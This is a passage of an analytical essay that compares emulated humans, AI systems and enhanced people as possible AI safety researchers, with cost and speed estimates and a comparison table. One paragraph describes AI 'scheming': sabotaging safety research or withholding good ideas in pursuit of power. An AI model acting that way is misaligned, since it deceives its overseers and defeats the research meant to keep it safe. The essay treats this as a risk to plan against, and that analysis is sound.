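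Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a working digital twin of the human brain about 20 years away. Stanford plans to train its own digital twin on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that it will be feasible or useful.

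AI is progressing much faster than this. At the rate METR's time horizons are growing, systems that can do most research will almost certainly arrive before a human emulation does.

They might then help build one, but biology would limit how much they could speed up the work. The memo estimates that learning how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, partly because cultured neurons take one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four more. If these steps must be done in sequence, the work would finish 7 to 20 months after AGI.

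### How fast would the first emulations run?

The memo estimates that an early emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. The software has to update every neuron every tenth of a millisecond of the emulation's own time, and all the chips have to finish one update before any can start the next. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have a tenth of a microsecond for each update, which is too short for a message to cross the network and return. Hanson's idea that an operator can buy more speed by adding processors would fail well before that point on today's hardware.

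This greatly weakens the case for emulated safety researchers. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives a team 20 subjective years rather than 4,000. At the memo's central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation, 1 percent of the AI chips in its projection for the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations. Over four years, they would do about as much thinking as 100 ordinary researchers, and the computing would cost about $28 billion.

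But a slow emulation saves little time by not consulting the public. At five times human speed, ten years of work takes 730 days, and ten one-day consultations add only 1.4 percent to that.

These figures assume detailed models of neurons running on current chips. Specialised hardware might remove the speed limit, and engineers might train a smaller neural network to behave like the emulation. The memo's author suspects that such a network could reproduce a person's behaviour over the next few seconds, but is much less confident that it would change over the years as the person would.

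### Can AI systems do the safety research?

Many researchers hope that AI systems can do the work that Salamon wanted emulations to do. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for aiming first at an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP first and then have its help.

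The main difficulty is telling whether the research is any good. Some work, including much of the research on making AI more capable, can be measured by a number that goes up when it succeeds. Some resembles ordinary science, where researchers can run an experiment or check a proof. Conceptual work, such as asking whether an argument for a system's safety covers every important danger, depends on people thinking it through, and they often disagree. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

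AI models did poorly on METR's tests of judgement, which supports his concern about conceptual work. A company that runs more of whatever scores well could produce plenty of capability research but little of the safety research it needs most.

AI systems might also work against the people using them. Carlsmith calls AI "scheming" if it actively undermines safety research in pursuit of power, for instance by sabotaging it or withholding good ideas. He also worries that developers might build safe automated researchers but not give them enough time or computing power.

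Automated research needn't stop for every human check. Carlsmith describes a process that keeps running while people evaluate its results, with people intervening only when they find a problem. This avoids most of the delay, but only for steps that people can undo.

Carlsmith thinks enhanced human researchers, including emulations, might have human-like values by default. He supports careful efforts to create them but considers it unwise to count on them. According to the memo, these researchers probably would not be more trustworthy than a language model, since developers can inspect the model's internal states more thoroughly and will have tested it far more.

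### Selection on three kinds of researcher

Biological enhancement is a third possibility. Scientists might, for example, select embryos or edit their genes so that more people grow up with exceptional ability. These people would still think at ordinary speed, and raising and educating them would take about 20 years.

| | Emulated researchers | AI systems | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to the public | About 5 times at first, perhaps 1,000 later | Very fast at reading and coding, slower when experiments set the pace | The same |
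| Time to add one more | Seconds, given a scan and spare hardware | Seconds, given spare hardware | About 20 years |
| Main rivals | AI systems, then other emulations | Other developers' AI systems | AI systems |
| Who decides which minds work | Whoever controls the scans and hardware | A few developers and their customers | Parents, regulators and employers |
| Pressure within the group to stop consulting | Weak at first, strong if they speed up | Already strong for routine approvals | Very weak |

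Enhanced people would have the least reason to stop consulting the public, because waiting for answers hardly slows a project that runs at human speed. Also, nobody could make copies of the person who consulted the public least. Enhanced people might still come to see themselves as an elite that knows better, but competition wouldn't be the cause.

A laboratory that can use AI systems today won't wait 20 years for children to grow up, and it has little reason to pay $40,000 an hour for an emulation when AI can do similar work far more cheaply. Using either kind of human researcher would probably require a law or treaty that restricted AI development, which would also remove much of the pressure to stop consulting. Without one, AI systems are the only fast researchers likely to exist in time. They already face the strongest pressure to stop consulting, although their developers could train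 them to consult.

### Choices for a research programme

Employers in Hanson's economy would copy the most productive workers. A safety programme could select for other traits, such as how candidates behave when people who know less overrule them. Salamon suggests testing an emulation repeatedly from the same starting point, then giving it a carefully defined role. The candidates would be an unusual group, because scanning destroys the brain. The testers would also gain a great deal of power over them. The corresponding choice for AI is what to train systems to do first. Carlsmith proposes experimental safety research, because people can check it.

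The programme would also have to decide how many different people to copy. Suppose each person has an independent 10 percent chance of eventually betraying the project. Twenty copies of one person might all share the same flaw, so there is roughly a 10 percent chance that the whole team betrays it. With 20 different people, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one does, but less than one chance in a million that most do. A varied team is therefore much safer, provided no member can do serious damage alone.

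Scanning a variety of people would take time, though. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. Scanning 20 people with the same equipment would take 20 years, while copying the first person 20 times would take almost no time once the hardware was ready. A programme racing against competitors would be tempted to rely on one person. AI developers face a milder version of this problem. Copies of one model share its flaws, but developers could use models from several companies.

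The faster a team thinks, the more consultation slows its work. Waiting one calendar day for an answer to each of ten questions would lengthen a project of ten subjective years by 1.4 percent at five times human speed and by 14 percent at 50 times. The public could reasonably ask to approve each increase in speed, starting while the team is slow enough that waiting for an answer would barely delay it.

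Researchers could settle technical questions themselves whenever an experiment or proof can show who is right. The public should keep the decisions that are hard to reverse, above all whether to build a superintelligence. Another such decision is whether to pass the point Carlsmith calls "hand-off", when humans stop playing a meaningful part in checking the research. A team under pressure could gradually pass that point without anyone deciding to, so the programme would need to define it in advance.

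Finally, a programme could start work now or wait for an international agreement to pause AI. The memo concludes that emulation would matter mainly during such a pause, and it estimates how much an early start would help. Suppose emulation takes T months to develop once the pause begins, and the pause has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. Finishing a small amount of time Δ earlier raises the chance that emulations arrive before the collapse by about

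hΔe^(−hT)

The increase in the chance is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that spending $100 million in advance would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so the chance would rise by less than one percentage point.

If that is right, waiting for an agreement before spending heavily on human emulation would lose little and avoid most of the danger the critics describe. Work on small animals is easier to justify on scientific grounds. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey that Schons led, estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars and help show how much biological detail an emulation needs. Automated safety research can't be postponed in the same way, because the companies that would use it are already building more capable systems.
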